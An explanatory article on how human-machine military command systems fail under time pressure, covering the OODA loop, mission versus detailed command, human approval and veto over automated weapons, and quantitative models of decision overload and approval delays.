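# How human-machine military command fails under time pressure

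## How a command system works and where machines enter it

Command and control (C2) is the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander directs forces. It carries information up a hierarchy and orders down it. Each level, such as a battalion or a division, is called an echelon. For most of history people did this work with couriers, maps and later radios. Software now does a growing share of it, and a modern headquarters is a human-machine team, in which people and automated systems share a task and depend on each other's output. Such a team can handle far more reports than an unaided staff, but it can also fail in new ways, particularly when time is short, communication links drop out or too few people remain to check what the machines produce.

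The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines command and control as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly ...". *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes command, the act of deciding and ordering, from control, which is monitoring what follows and influencing it through direction and feedback. A commander can keep command but lose control, for instance when the radio fails just after an order goes out.

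### One report, from sensor to shot

Suppose a drone crew sees an enemy rocket launcher stop beside a wood. The launcher will drive off 20 minutes after the crew first sees it. The only friendly weapon in range is a rocket battery controlled by the division, three echelons above the crew. The times below are invented for illustration.

| Who | What they add | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Drone crew | Judges that the vehicle is a launcher; sends its position and a picture | 2 |
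| Battalion | Plots the position; checks that no friendly patrol is nearby | 3 |
| Brigade | Compares the report with radio intercepts and other sensors; ranks it against other targets | 5 |
| Division | Checks the airspace and the rules of engagement; decides to fire | 4 |
| Division to battery | Passes the order down | 2 |
| Rocket battery | Computes, aims and fires; the rockets fly | 3 |
| **Total** | | **19** |

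The report changes as it moves up the chain of command. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6* (1996), which the Corps still lists as current, distinguishes four grades of information. The drone's video signal is raw data. A picture with map coordinates is processed data. Once the brigade has weighed the report's reliability and importance, it has knowledge. Understanding comes when somebody grasps why the launcher is there and what the enemy will probably do next. Each step leaves fewer pieces to think about, without which a commander would have too much detail to absorb.

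Each node also delays the report, and the people there interpret it a little differently. A reader further up loses the observer's sense of how doubtful the sighting was. The drone crew may have thought "probably a launcher", but the division's duty officer sees a crisp red symbol on a screen, and the Marine Corps chapter warns that an impressive display makes information look especially reliable.

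Commanders sometimes bypass the chain of command with what the chapter calls a directed telescope, meaning a trusted officer or a sensor that reports straight to them. A live drone feed in a division headquarters is one example. A directed telescope saves time and avoids distortion, though careless use can damage subordinates' trust.

Larger decisions are made over longer periods. The U.S. Naval War College's *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025) places battles and engagements at the tactical level, the campaigns that link them to strategy at the operational level, and national objectives at the strategic level. The launcher is a tactical problem. A fleet headquarters, working at the operational level, may spend the same day reviewing targets for one to three days ahead and drafting concepts for four or five days ahead. The U.S. Army's full planning process has seven steps, from receiving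 a mission to issuing orders, and McDowell and colleagues call the Army's current approach linear and time-consuming.

### Who may decide

Most of the 19 minutes come from the rule that the division decides. Armies have long argued about such rules. In detailed command, superiors prescribe how to do a task and subordinates ask before departing from the plan. In mission command, superiors state the goal and subordinates choose how to reach it.

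The military historian Martin van Creveld, quoted in the Marine Corps chapter, argued that an organisation that lacks the information its task requires can either process more information or rearrange itself and the task so that it needs less. If it does neither, its performance drops. Detailed command processes more information. It is slow because facts must reach the top before anyone decides, and it works badly when the links between levels of command fail. Mission command needs less information but requires training and trust.

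The U.S. Army traces mission command to nineteenth-century Prussia, whose reformers saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The Army says delegation reduces the number of decisions made at higher echelons and shortens response times at lower ones. Both American services prefer mission command, and they base their case on military history and experience, not controlled comparisons. Neither service considers it right for every situation. The Army accepts tighter control for an air assault or a river crossing, where many units must act together in a short time.

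In command by permission, a subordinate proposes an action and waits for a superior to approve it. In command by negation, the subordinate reports an intended action and carries it out unless a superior forbids it. The U.S. Navy uses command by negation in its dispersed fleets, and allied navies call it command by veto. The two arrangements can look alike when radios work and superiors answer quickly, but when the superior is silent, the action goes ahead only under command by negation.

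### Boyd's loop

The best-known description of the whole cycle is the OODA loop, which John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel, developed in the 1970s. It has four stages. People observe their own forces, the enemy and the surroundings. They orient themselves by working out what the observations mean. They decide, either by instant reaction or by deliberate planning. Then they act, which includes passing on the order, supervising it and watching the results. Those results become the next observations. In a hierarchy, many of these loops run at once and at different speeds.

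According to the Marine Corps chapter, a side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has responded to the previous change, so the slower side's actions fit the facts less and less. Speed matters only relative to the opponent's, and a small lead in tempo can be enough if a force exploits it repeatedly.

The OODA loop is easily reduced to the slogan "be faster". Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that this popular version drops most of what Boyd had in mind. In Boyd's fuller version, orientation is central. It draws on experience, culture and new information, and it shapes what people notice as well as what they decide. A staff that expects launchers may mistake a farm vehicle for one, and a quicker loop then means it fires rockets at the farmer sooner. The slogan also misstates the doctrine in the Marine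 Corps chapter, which calls for "meaningful action" as well as rapid action.

Other critics, whom Johnson also reviews, go further and find the loop too abstract to test and of little use beyond tactics, for example in a nuclear crisis. Its defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy, not a tested model. That reply seems fair, but an analogy cannot establish that the side with the shorter loop will win. It can still help an analyst ask at which stage a delay or a mistake arose.

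### Where machines now act

Machines entered command systems at the observation stage. A command system records each detected object as a track, with its position, motion and assigned identity. When several sensors detect the same vehicle, they create several tracks, and software merges the duplicates. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande's *Defining Autonomy* (CSIS, 2026) describes Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield system that volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map. Delta now takes in drone video, commercial satellite data, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. The nearest American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026. Bondar and Mande note that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, and doubt that it can easily be extended to directing thousands of drones.

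Further along the loop, air-defence software ranks approaching tracks by the threat they pose. Target-recognition software picks out likely targets in drone video, which is already routine in Ukraine. Most of these tools are decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend actions and leave the decision to a person.

Drafting plans is a newer use for machines. McDowell and colleagues, most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, proposed software that would generate, analyse and compare many courses of action at once. Officers would correct a draft in ordinary language, for example by telling the system to approach from the other side to stay out of sight, and would make the final choice. In 2024 this was still a vision, but it shows how far expectations have moved since 1996, when the Marine Corps thought machines were good at processing data and somewhat useful for interpreting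 it, but that no artificial intelligence of the day could exercise judgement. Johnson still doubted in 2022 that machines could reliably help commanders understand a strategic situation.

Some machines release weapons themselves. A ship's close-defence gun can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile once the crew has switched it to automatic. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, also covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Small drones remain more labour-intensive. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a typical strike by one first-person-view drone, including a commander who decides whether to engage. They are not quite consistent about full autonomy, writing first that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself and later that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems.

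### Approving, vetoing and setting the rules

"A human is in the loop" can describe quite different arrangements. *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (Hinote, 2024) makes the usual distinction between a person in the loop, who must approve each decision before anything happens, and a person on the loop, who can stop a decision but need not approve it. Clint Hinote, a retired U.S. Air Force general, also describes people deciding in advance where, when and against what kinds of target force is allowed. A machine may then act within those limits without anyone watching the particular case.

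These arrangements between people and machines resemble the older ones between superiors and subordinates. Approval works like command by permission, and a veto works like command by negation. Rules set beforehand resemble mission command, but the U.S. Army expects a subordinate to use initiative when existing orders no longer make sense, whereas a machine may keep applying its preset limits. Hinote therefore wants staffs who can spot when an algorithm has departed from the commander's intent and correct it while the fighting continues.

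He offers a provisional division of labour and says some of it will prove wrong. Only people would set the rules of engagement and decide to go to war or to stop early. People and machines would choose tactics together. Machines would identify targets and match weapons to them, subject to a human veto. This last arrangement relies heavily on the veto, which works only if a person has time to notice the proposal, understand it and object.

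Approval has a similar weakness. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) set out the principle, from the debate on "meaningful human control", that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding why, is not acceptable control.

Official language blurs these differences. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news article of June 2026, a Defense Department official states that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. Yet the directive defines an autonomous weapon as a system that selects and attacks targets by itself once somebody has switched it on. Both statements can be true only if "in the loop" includes the person who switched the weapon on. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's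 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. Asking what happens if the person does nothing is therefore safer than relying on these labels.

### Scarce resources and the decision margin

Three resources limit any of these arrangements. The first is time. The second is communications capacity, and McDowell and colleagues expect future forces to work with links that are intermittent or jammed by an enemy. The third is staff and materiel, meaning people to read reports and weapons or vehicles to act on them. A fleet's operations centre, for instance, borrows all its staff from the permanent departments, according to the U.S. Naval War College, so every extra working group takes somebody away from other work.

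A headquarters can often trade one resource for another. Sending video instead of a line of text uses more bandwidth but may save a round of questions. A second reviewer catches mistakes but adds minutes to the process.

The decision margin puts the time constraint into one number:

decision margin = time available before action is useless − time the command system needs to decide and act

For the launcher, the margin is 20 − 19 = 1 minute. If jamming cuts the link between battalion and brigade for four minutes, the system needs 23 minutes and the margin falls to −3, so the rockets land after the launcher has left.

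Software can recover some of that time. If a program that merges tracks cuts the brigade's work from five minutes to one, the total falls to 15 minutes and the margin rises to 5, enough to cover the delay from jamming. But suppose the program wrongly merges the launcher with a lorry that another unit reported an hour ago, and the brigade spends six minutes separating them. The total is then 21 minutes and the margin is −1, slightly worse than with no software and no jamming. The brigade also has six fewer minutes for the rest of its queue.

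A positive margin shows only that the action would come in time. Rockets that hit the wrong vehicle after 15 minutes were punctual.

### Individual errors and system failures

In the jamming example, everyone did the job without mistakes and in the usual time, but the strike still failed because the organisation had left itself only one minute of slack. An individual error occurs when, for example, one person misreads a screen that most trained colleagues would have read correctly, and somebody usually catches it. A system failure occurs when the organisation makes errors likely or cannot correct them. A rough test is to imagine another competent person in the same seat with the same information and time. If the outcome would probably have been the same, replacing the person will not help much.

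The 2012 version of the American directive, as described at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), already listed causes of both kinds, including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, lost communications, jamming and decoys. Any of these can lead to an "unintended engagement", in which force damages people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack.

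Madison and colleagues give two cases from before the current generation of AI tools. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit and caused casualties. They trace the attack to broken communications between scattered units that relied on radio and had not briefed one another face to face. At Kunduz in Afghanistan in 2015, U.S. forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital and killed 42 people. They attribute the bombing to inadequate intelligence, poor communication, a failure to identify the target positively and a failure to follow the rules of engagement. Each summary is only one paragraph long and doesn't replace the official investigations. But the Kunduz case shows why it matters to distinguish individual fault from the conditions people work in. Breaking the rules of engagement sounds like one person's fault, but with the same poor intelligence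 and communication, the next crew might have made the same mistake.

The sociologist Charles Perrow, on whom Johnson draws, explained why such conditions are hard to remove. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, which favours letting the people nearest the problem respond. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another with little slack, so people must coordinate a fast response to a fault before it spreads, which favours central control. A system with both properties needs both local and central control, and these conflict. Johnson classes machine-learning algorithms as tightly coupled systems. The launcher strike had only one spare minute, so it was tightly coupled even before anyone added an algorithm.

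## How errors create more decisions than a headquarters can handle

In the launcher example, software wrongly merged two tracks and the brigade spent six minutes separating them. All of that extra work came from the mistake, not from any new outside report. One such mistake is a nuisance, but a staff that is already hurrying will hurry more to make up the six minutes, and hurried people make more mistakes. Each mistake adds work, so the staff can end up with more decisions than it can handle even if the enemy does nothing new.

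Kott, Hubbard and Martin (2001), in *Instability of distributed decision making in command and control systems*, call this process autocatalytic decision overload. The term comes from chemistry, where the product of an autocatalytic reaction speeds up the reaction. They argue that this overload may be a key mechanism in the catastrophic collapse of command systems. Their argument requires that people err more often as their workload rises and that wrong orders lead to requests for new decisions. There is a century of evidence that hurried individuals err more, but much less evidence about hurried teams and almost none about whether wrong orders lead to such requests.

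### Haste and error in individuals

Psychologists call the link between haste and error the speed-accuracy trade-off. In 1911 Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length, asked which was longer, and found that their accuracy varied with the time they took. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews later studies, which found the same pattern in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants. The leading explanation is that the brain collects noisy evidence until it has enough to choose an answer. Somebody in a hurry settles for less evidence, so the noise is more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

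Many experimenters measure the trade-off between speed and accuracy by imposing deadlines. Heitz and a colleague asked people to name the middle letter of a string such as HHSHH, with deadlines between 200 and 700 milliseconds. The fastest answers were about as accurate as guesses. With more time, accuracy climbed quickly and then levelled off. Researchers often convert these results into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. When the log-odds rise in a straight line with time, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve called a logistic.

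Kott and colleagues use the same family of curve, but they plot errors against workload:

f(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^((x−a)/b))

Here x is the number of decisions a staff must make in a fixed period, and f(x) is the fraction it gets wrong. The constant a is the workload at which half the decisions are wrong, so a larger a means a more capable staff. The constant b sets how gradually the error rate rises around that workload. With a = 10 and b = 1, the staff gets about 2% of its decisions wrong at a workload of 6, 12% at 8, 50% at 10 and 88% at 12.

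This is a reasonable sketch of the laboratory findings, except that accuracy in the model can fall to zero. In the experiments that Heitz reviews, it falls only to the level of guessing, which is 50% when there are two possible answers. This difference affects how severely the model collapses, as the arithmetic below shows.

People can also delay the decline. Palada, Neal and colleagues (2018) gave people many things to classify at once and varied the time pressure. Participants could respond by making more effort to process information faster or by becoming less cautious, but only becoming less cautious necessarily reduces accuracy.

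### The thinner evidence for teams

Members of a command staff can help or obstruct one another. Jin and Levis (1990), in *Effects of Organizational Structure on Performance*, tested fifteen teams on a simulated naval air battle. Each team had two people, most of them students, and a computer that played the third member. The teams had to identify incoming aircraft and send fighters to intercept them. In the parallel version, all three members had equal authority and conferred about aircraft that more than one of them saw. In the hierarchical version, two subordinates reported those aircraft to a supervisor and waited for instructions.

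As the time available shrank, accuracy held up for a while and then dropped steeply. The drop began, on average, at about 62 seconds in the hierarchical teams and 59 seconds in the parallel ones. Jin and Levis had predicted that accuracy would drop first in the hierarchical teams, because their subordinates carried the heaviest workload, and they count the hypothesis as confirmed. But the gap is small compared with the variation between teams, which had a standard deviation of 10 seconds in the hierarchy and 17 in the parallel structure. Jin and Levis also located each drop by fitting two straight lines to a team's results, a method that will produce a bend even when the results follow a fairly smooth curve.

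In the hierarchical teams, people stopped sending required messages at about the same level of time pressure at which accuracy collapsed. They concentrated on aircraft in their own sectors and neglected coordination, which reduced each person's workload but made the team perform worse.

Adelman, Miller and colleagues (2003), in *Using Brunswikian theory and a longitudinal design to study how hierarchical teams*, found a similar limit in three-person teams. At first, members maintained their performance by thinking faster, sending information before anyone asked for it and skipping some activities. Beyond some level of pressure, this no longer worked. That level differed from team to team, so a planner could not have predicted one team's limit from another's.

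*Analysis of Manual Threat Evaluation and Weapons Assignment (TEWA) in the AN/TSQ-73* (Jorgensen and Strub, 1979) reports a U.S. Army test of three crews of soldiers in a prototype air-defence command post. One operator identified aircraft and another assigned missile units to the hostile ones. Identification slowed by only about two seconds for each aircraft added to the attacking wave. Weapon assignment was already slowing sharply at eight aircraft and took 176 seconds per aircraft in waves of 16. In larger waves the time per aircraft fell to about 100 seconds, perhaps because the operators had switched to quicker and cruder choices. The crews completed about 70% of the assignments they should have made in small and medium waves, and about 49% in waves of 25 or more.

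These figures are consistent with a limit beyond which people rush instead of using judgement. But they show how many assignments were completed, not how many were wrong, and three crews are too few to establish the exact shape of a curve.

### Orders that come back

The model of Kott and colleagues has a command layer that makes decisions and an execution layer that carries them out. Time passes in equal steps, numbered k, and in each step the command layer deals with everything awaiting it.

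- x₁(k) is the number of decisions facing the command layer in step k.
- x₂(k) is the number of requests that the execution layer sends back up in that step.
- u is the number of new tasks that arrive from outside in each step.
- K is the number of new requests that each wrong order causes.

Suppose the division sends the rocket battery the wrong coordinates, and the rockets hit an empty field. The battery asks for a correction, and the drone crew, which saw the miss, asks for another strike. One wrong order has caused two new requests, so K = 2. If half of all wrong orders caused no new requests and the other half caused one each, K would be 0.5.

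Two equations describe how the work circulates:

x₁(k+1) = x₂(k) + u

x₂(k+1) = K · x₁(k) · f(x₁(k))

In the first equation, the command layer's next workload is the requests from below plus the new tasks from outside. In the second, x₁ · f(x₁) is the number of wrong orders. Each wrong order causes K requests, and correct orders cause none.

The system is in balance when x₁ and x₂ stay the same from one step to the next. The second equation then gives x₂ = K · x₁ · f(x₁). Putting that into the first gives x₁ = K · x₁ · f(x₁) + u, which rearranges to

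u = x₁ · (1 − K · f(x₁))

This is the outside workload that corresponds to a steady total of x₁ decisions. The table gives its values for a = 10 and b = 1.

| Decisions per step (x₁) | Share wrong | Outside tasks (u) if K = 2 | Outside tasks (u) if K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 4.93 | 4.98 |
| 6 | 1.8% | 5.78 | 5.95 |
| 7 | 4.7% | 6.34 | 6.83 |
| 7.3 | 6.3% | **6.38** | 7.07 |
| 8 | 12% | 6.09 | 7.52 |
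| 9 | 27% | 4.16 | **7.79** |
| 10 | 50% | 0 | 7.50 |
| 12 | 88% | impossible | 6.72 |
| 14 | 98% | impossible | 7.13 |
| 16 | 99.8% | impossible | 8.02 |

With K = 2, the headquarters can keep up with at most 6.38 outside tasks per step. Above that, every round of orders produces more requests than the last, and once nearly all orders are wrong, the workload roughly doubles each time the requests come back. At ten decisions per step, five orders are wrong and cause ten new requests, which fully occupy the staff even with no outside tasks.

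At the peak, only 6.3% of orders are wrong, so a commander who watched the error rate could easily conclude that the headquarters had capacity to spare.

With K = 0.5, the peak comes at 7.79 tasks. Past the peak, the workload levels off at about 15.5 decisions per step, because each wrong order causes less than one new request. The staff is then issuing orders at twice the rate at which tasks arrive, and more than 99% of them are wrong.

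Once a staff has collapsed, it recovers only if the outside workload falls below the level that caused the collapse. Suppose that K = 0.5 and the staff collapses when the outside workload rises to 7.9 tasks per step. If the workload then drops to 7, the staff still faces about 13.7 decisions per step and gets more than 97% of them wrong, whereas a fresh staff with the same workload would settle at about 7.2 decisions and get 6% wrong. The collapsed staff doesn't recover until the outside workload falls below 6.71.

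### A short surge can be enough

A headquarters can also collapse when its usual workload is within the limit. With K = 2 and a steady 6 tasks per step, the workload settles at 6.3 decisions per step. An order takes one step to go down the chain of command and its consequences take another to come back, so a single burst of 1.5 extra tasks raises the workload in every second step. In those steps it is 7.8, 7.6, 7.2, 6.8 and so on, falling back towards 6.3.

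With a burst of 2 extra tasks instead, the number of decisions goes from 8.3 to 8.6, 9.3, 12.4, 28.6 and then 63.1 over successive rounds. The dividing line between the two outcomes is about 8.1 decisions. The two cases look much alike for the first few rounds, and by the time the second is clearly out of control, the burst that caused it is long over.

In *Disaster Dynamics* (2002), Rudolph and Repenning found a similar threshold in a model they built from accident studies. They started from the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife airport, which killed 583 people. Before the collision, the KLM crew had coped with a diversion, a strict limit on duty hours, drifting cloud and garbled messages from the control tower. None of these was very unusual by itself. In the model, such interruptions wait in a pile until somebody resolves them, and any that people handle wrongly stay there.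 Moderate pressure makes people resolve more interruptions per minute, but past a certain point heavier pressure makes them resolve fewer. The simulated organisation recovered when the rate of interruptions doubled for one minute, but it collapsed after a one-minute increase of 120%, even though the rate then returned to normal.

The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because both assume that performance falls steeply under heavy load and that badly handled work does not go away. A threshold follows almost directly from those assumptions. Rudolph and Repenning take their performance curve from the Yerkes-Dodson law, which came from experiments that gave mice electric shocks in a maze. They acknowledge that critics dispute how well the findings replicate, but defend using the curve for emergencies that last minutes or a few hours.

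### From two layers to a whole hierarchy

A real force has many headquarters, so Kott and colleagues extended the model to larger networks. In their simulated hierarchy, performance stayed nearly constant as the workload rose, then collapsed rapidly. Overload also spread between headquarters. An overloaded headquarters sends wrong orders, its subordinates send queries and corrections back, and unresolved problems reach the next echelon up. If that echelon is overloaded too, it sends wrong orders to all its subordinates, including some that had been coping well, so a brigade in a quiet sector can fail because of trouble in a neighbouring one.

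One possible remedy is a broker, a person or program that watches each unit's workload and moves tasks from busy units to idle ones. In the two-part model, suppose that one headquarters receives 8 tasks per step and an identical one receives 4, both with K = 2. The first is above its limit of 6.38 and collapses. If a broker moves two tasks per step from the first to the second, each receives 6, and both run steadily with about 2% of their orders wrong.

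Reallocating tasks no longer helps once the two headquarters together receive more than 12.76 tasks. The gain also depends on either headquarters being able to do the other's work equally well, which is doubtful for tasks that require local knowledge.

The broker also makes decisions itself. It must judge who is overloaded, which tasks can move and who should take them, and most of this work comes when many units are near their limits. If it makes mistakes in its hurry, it sends tasks to units that cannot perform them, and those tasks come back. The broker then has its own error curve, and its failure affects every unit because they all depend on it. The three researchers also used their work to advise staffs that want to prevent a collapse and attackers who want to cause one.

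### Testing the cascade

This qualitative model shows how a collapse could happen, but it cannot predict the workload at which a particular division will fail, because there are no measured values of a, b and K for a real headquarters. The values 10 and 1 are illustrative.

Varying the parameters shows which ones would be worth measuring. Raising K from 0.5 to 3 lowers the limit from 7.8 tasks to 6.0. With K held at 2, raising b from 1 to 2 makes errors begin at lighter workloads and cuts the limit from 6.4 tasks to 4.6. The limit therefore depends heavily on the early part of the error curve, where a staff makes its first few mistakes. This part is also the hardest to observe because mistakes there are rare. K matters most past the limit, where it determines whether the workload levels off or grows out of control.

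If an overloaded staff gets half its decisions right by luck, instead of getting them all wrong, then with K = 2 the limit rises to about 7.05. Past that point, the workload grows by roughly the same amount each time the requests come back, instead of doubling. The staff still fails, but it has more time to notice. Luck helps less when there are many possible answers, since an officer who picks one of ten batteries at random will usually pick the wrong one.

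A bigger objection is that the simulated command layer attempts every decision in every step and never changes its procedures, whereas people set trivial requests aside and adapt how they work. *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* describes four crews that worked in a simulated air-defence centre at the RAND Corporation between 1952 and 1954. It explains their behaviour by comparing an organisation to a living organism that adapts, and concludes that complex systems need to be flexible enough to let people learn. The crews used their resources differently as they gained experience, so the model's *a* could rise with practice.

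The model can still apply when teams adapt, because adaptation may only move the limit. The teams that Adelman and colleagues studied adapted skilfully and still reached a level of pressure they could not handle. Some adaptations also make the problem worse. The students in Jin and Levis's hierarchical teams saved time by dropping coordination messages. In a real headquarters, an uncoordinated order may have to be corrected an hour later, so the same shortcut could reduce the immediate workload but raise K.

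A proper test of whether errors cascade would let wrong orders return as new work, count the requests each one caused, and vary that number while the outside workload stayed fixed. None of these experiments did so. In Jin and Levis's study, a task ended once the team had allocated its aircraft, so a bad allocation could not create more work. Jorgensen and Strub timed the operators' actions but could not separate the kinds of error because of faulty tapes and uncontrolled instructions to the crews. The evidence supports a limit on how much hurried people can do well. It does not show that their errors push a headquarters past that limit, though this is plausible and Tenerife illustrates it.

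### What a machine adds

The case for adding a machine is that it raises a. Software that sorts reports and fills in forms lets the same staff handle more decisions before half of them go wrong. If a rises from 10 to 12 and K stays at 2, the limit on outside tasks rises by more than a quarter, from 6.4 to 8.15.

But a machine that finds targets or flags anomalies also raises u, because somebody has to decide about each item it produces. Suppose the staff handled 6 tasks per step before the machine arrived. If the machine raises that by 25%, to 7.5, the staff is still within its new limit. If it raises it by 40%, to 8.4, the staff collapses, even though every member is more capable than before. A buyer who tested only how quickly operators handled each item would miss this.

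The machine can also change K. Software can reduce the harm from mistakes by catching a mistyped coordinate before the order goes out, but it can also spread a wrong order further by sending every order to more units at once. If each wrong order caused three requests instead of two, the limit in this example would fall from 8.15 to about 7.8.

Full automation removes the human error curve from the task. *Experiments on the Performance of an Automatic Air Defense System* (Sinaiko and Shpiner, 1960) describes tests of a computer called Cornfield against simulated bombers, with no people involved in its decisions. As the number of targets rose from 22 to 37, the share Cornfield shot down fell gradually, from 91% to 85% with six interceptors and from 68% to 57% with three. The simulation had no background noise, which made the targets easy to track, so the results show little about how a machine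 handles confusing data. They do suggest that performance need not collapse under overload when the decision-maker's accuracy doesn't depend on time pressure.

Jorgensen and Strub expected air-defence crews to work manually until the number of tracks overwhelmed them, then switch the system to automatic and supervise it with the power to override. The operator would no longer have to choose weapons but would still have to judge the machine's choices, and there could be many of them. In Cornfield's own records, the computer with six interceptors made 26 weapon assignments against 22 targets and 63 against 37, because it kept reconsidering which interceptor should chase which bomber. Nobody had to approve these assignments, but an officer with that job would have had to make nearly two and a half times as many decisions when the number of targets grew by about two-thirds.

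## How layers of approval and delay make orders arrive too late

If an officer had to approve each of Cornfield's assignments, the interceptors would also have to wait for the officer's answers. This would delay orders even if nobody were overloaded or made a mistake. Boyd's loop leaves out this delay. As *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out, the loop describes the steps a single decision-maker goes through and omits both the limits of that person's authority and the communication between echelons.

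### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a battery may fire only after several officers have approved the strike, one after another. Each officer takes one minute on average. A simple model of the variation is the exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and longer ones are increasingly rare. The chance that one officer answers within t minutes is then 1 − e^(−t), or about 86% for two minutes.

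With longer chains it is easier to count approvals than to add up times. If each officer starts when the previous one finishes, the number of approvals completed in t minutes follows a Poisson distribution with mean t. In two minutes, the chance of completing none is 13.5%, exactly one 27.1%, exactly two 27.1% and exactly three 18.0%. A chain of k approvals is late if the officers have completed fewer than k of them, so the chance that it finishes in time is

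P = 1 − e^(−t) · (1 + t + t²/2! + … + t^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

This is the Erlang distribution, named after an engineer who studied waiting times at telephone exchanges.

| Approvals needed | Chance of finishing within 2 minutes | Minutes needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 59% | 3.9 |
| 3 | 32% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 14% | 6.7 |

Two approvals take two minutes on average. If only two minutes were available for them, about four requests in ten would be late, even though a planner who worked from averages would find a decision margin of zero and expect the order to arrive just in time. A planner who wants to be 90% sure the order will arrive in time must allow roughly an extra minute and a half for each additional approval that averages one minute.

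The formula assumes that the officers' times are independent, so a slow answer from one doesn't make a slow answer from the next more likely. Jamming or a mass attack would slow all of them together. In the extreme case, all four officers take the same time as each other, and the chance of finishing within two minutes rises from 14% to 39% because they are sometimes all quick at once. But shared delays do the most damage to plans that seemed to have plenty of time, and the chance of finishing within eight minutes falls from 96% to 86%.

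The exponential distribution is also a strong assumption. Under it, an officer who has had the request for three minutes is no closer to answering than one who has just received it. That is reasonable if most of the delay comes from waiting for somebody to pick up the phone, but not if it comes from reading the file. If every approval instead took exactly one minute, an order needing two approvals would always meet a two-minute deadline, and one needing three would always miss it.

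Extra layers of approval make orders late because each layer usually adds time, not because more signatures are harmful in themselves. Four approvals that average 15 seconds each have a 96% chance of finishing within two minutes, compared with 86% for a single approval that averages one minute.

### Wallace's model of one and two stages

Rodrick Wallace, of the New York State Psychiatric Institute, makes the much stronger claim in *Detailed Command vs. Mission Command* (2025) that even some micromanagement can be catastrophic. He compares a hierarchy to a cancer that develops only after several mutations in turn. In his model, mission command has one stage and detailed command has two or more.

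The model starts with three rates: how fast parts of the organisation can communicate with one another, how fast information arrives from outside, and how fast materiel arrives. These rates affect one another; drone video, for example, is of little use to a staff without working radios. Wallace therefore puts them in a matrix and reduces it to a single number Z, the resource rate. The simplest version multiplies the three rates together, so halving any one of them halves Z. Wallace doubts that real cases are so simple but assumes that some single number will be enough.

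Next comes the "cognition rate" L, which Wallace borrows from chemistry. Only molecules with enough energy react, and heating the mixture raises the share that do. In the model, information capacity takes the place of energy. The threshold is R₀, the capacity the organisation needs to keep its errors tolerable, an idea related to the data-rate theorem on controlling unstable systems. A quantity g, which depends on Z, takes the place of temperature. With the scale constant set to 1, the formulas are

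one stage: L = e^(−R₀/g)

two stages: L = (1 + R₀/g) · e^(−R₀/g)

Wallace then varies β, which sets how fast resources arrive and also represents the organisation's level of arousal. With one stage, the cognition rate plotted against β forms a broad inverted U, like the Yerkes-Dodson curve that Rudolph and Repenning used, but with two stages it forms only two narrow spikes.

The formulas for L do not explain the difference, because for any given g the two-stage formula gives the higher value. The explanation lies in which values of g the model permits. Wallace ties g to a quantity F, modelled on the free energy of physics. If y stands for F/g, the conditions are

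one stage: y · e^(−y) = F

two stages: y² · e^(−y) = F

In the one-stage condition, the left side has no lower limit but never exceeds 1/e, about 0.37, so a solution exists for every F up to 0.37. In the two-stage condition, the left side cannot be negative, and for positive g it never exceeds 4/e², about 0.54, so F must lie between 0 and 0.54. As arousal rises in Wallace's example, F falls from above both upper limits to well below zero and then climbs back. A one-stage system has a solution throughout the bottom of that dip. A two-stage system has one only while F passes between 0.54 and 0, once on the way down and again on the way up, which produces the two spikes.

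Everywhere else, the equations' only solutions have an imaginary part. Wallace interprets these solutions as "hallucination" at low arousal and "panic" at high arousal.

The model also covers units that share a limited stock of both time and resources. Wallace uses a standard method from economics to give each constraint a shadow price, which is the gain in total performance from one more minute or one more unit of resource. If an extra minute raises the chance of success by four percentage points and an extra unit of bandwidth raises it by two, a minute is worth two units of bandwidth. When a force has divided its time well, one more minute is worth the same to every unit. Otherwise, the force should move minutes to the units where they are worth more. This method is sound and useful, but Wallace then uses the ratio of the two prices, the amount of resource a minute is worth, as the speed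 at which resources change over time. Wallace calls this a "mild abuse of formalism" and again finds a fairly regular pattern for one stage and an incoherent one for two.

With enough random disturbance, or noise, even the one-stage system collapses. Wallace had earlier argued in *Command and its discontents* (2022) that commanders who fail to understand the structure of a conflict experience this failure as growing noise, which eventually brings on a strategic collapse, often a sudden one.

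### Acting on old reports

Delay causes a different kind of trouble when a headquarters keeps adjusting something on the basis of reports that are already out of date. Wallace represents this with the equation

dZ/dt = β − α · Z(t − τ)

Here Z is the quantity the headquarters is trying to keep steady, β is its growth rate, α is how strongly the headquarters corrects Z, and τ is the age of the reports.

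Suppose Z is the number of drones over a sector. New drones arrive at a steady rate of β per minute, and each minute the division sends away a fraction α of the number in its latest report. Arrivals and departures balance when Z is β/α. When Z is higher, the division sends away more drones than arrive. If its reports are old, it keeps doing this after the surplus has gone, which creates a shortage. It then overcorrects in the other direction by sending away too few.

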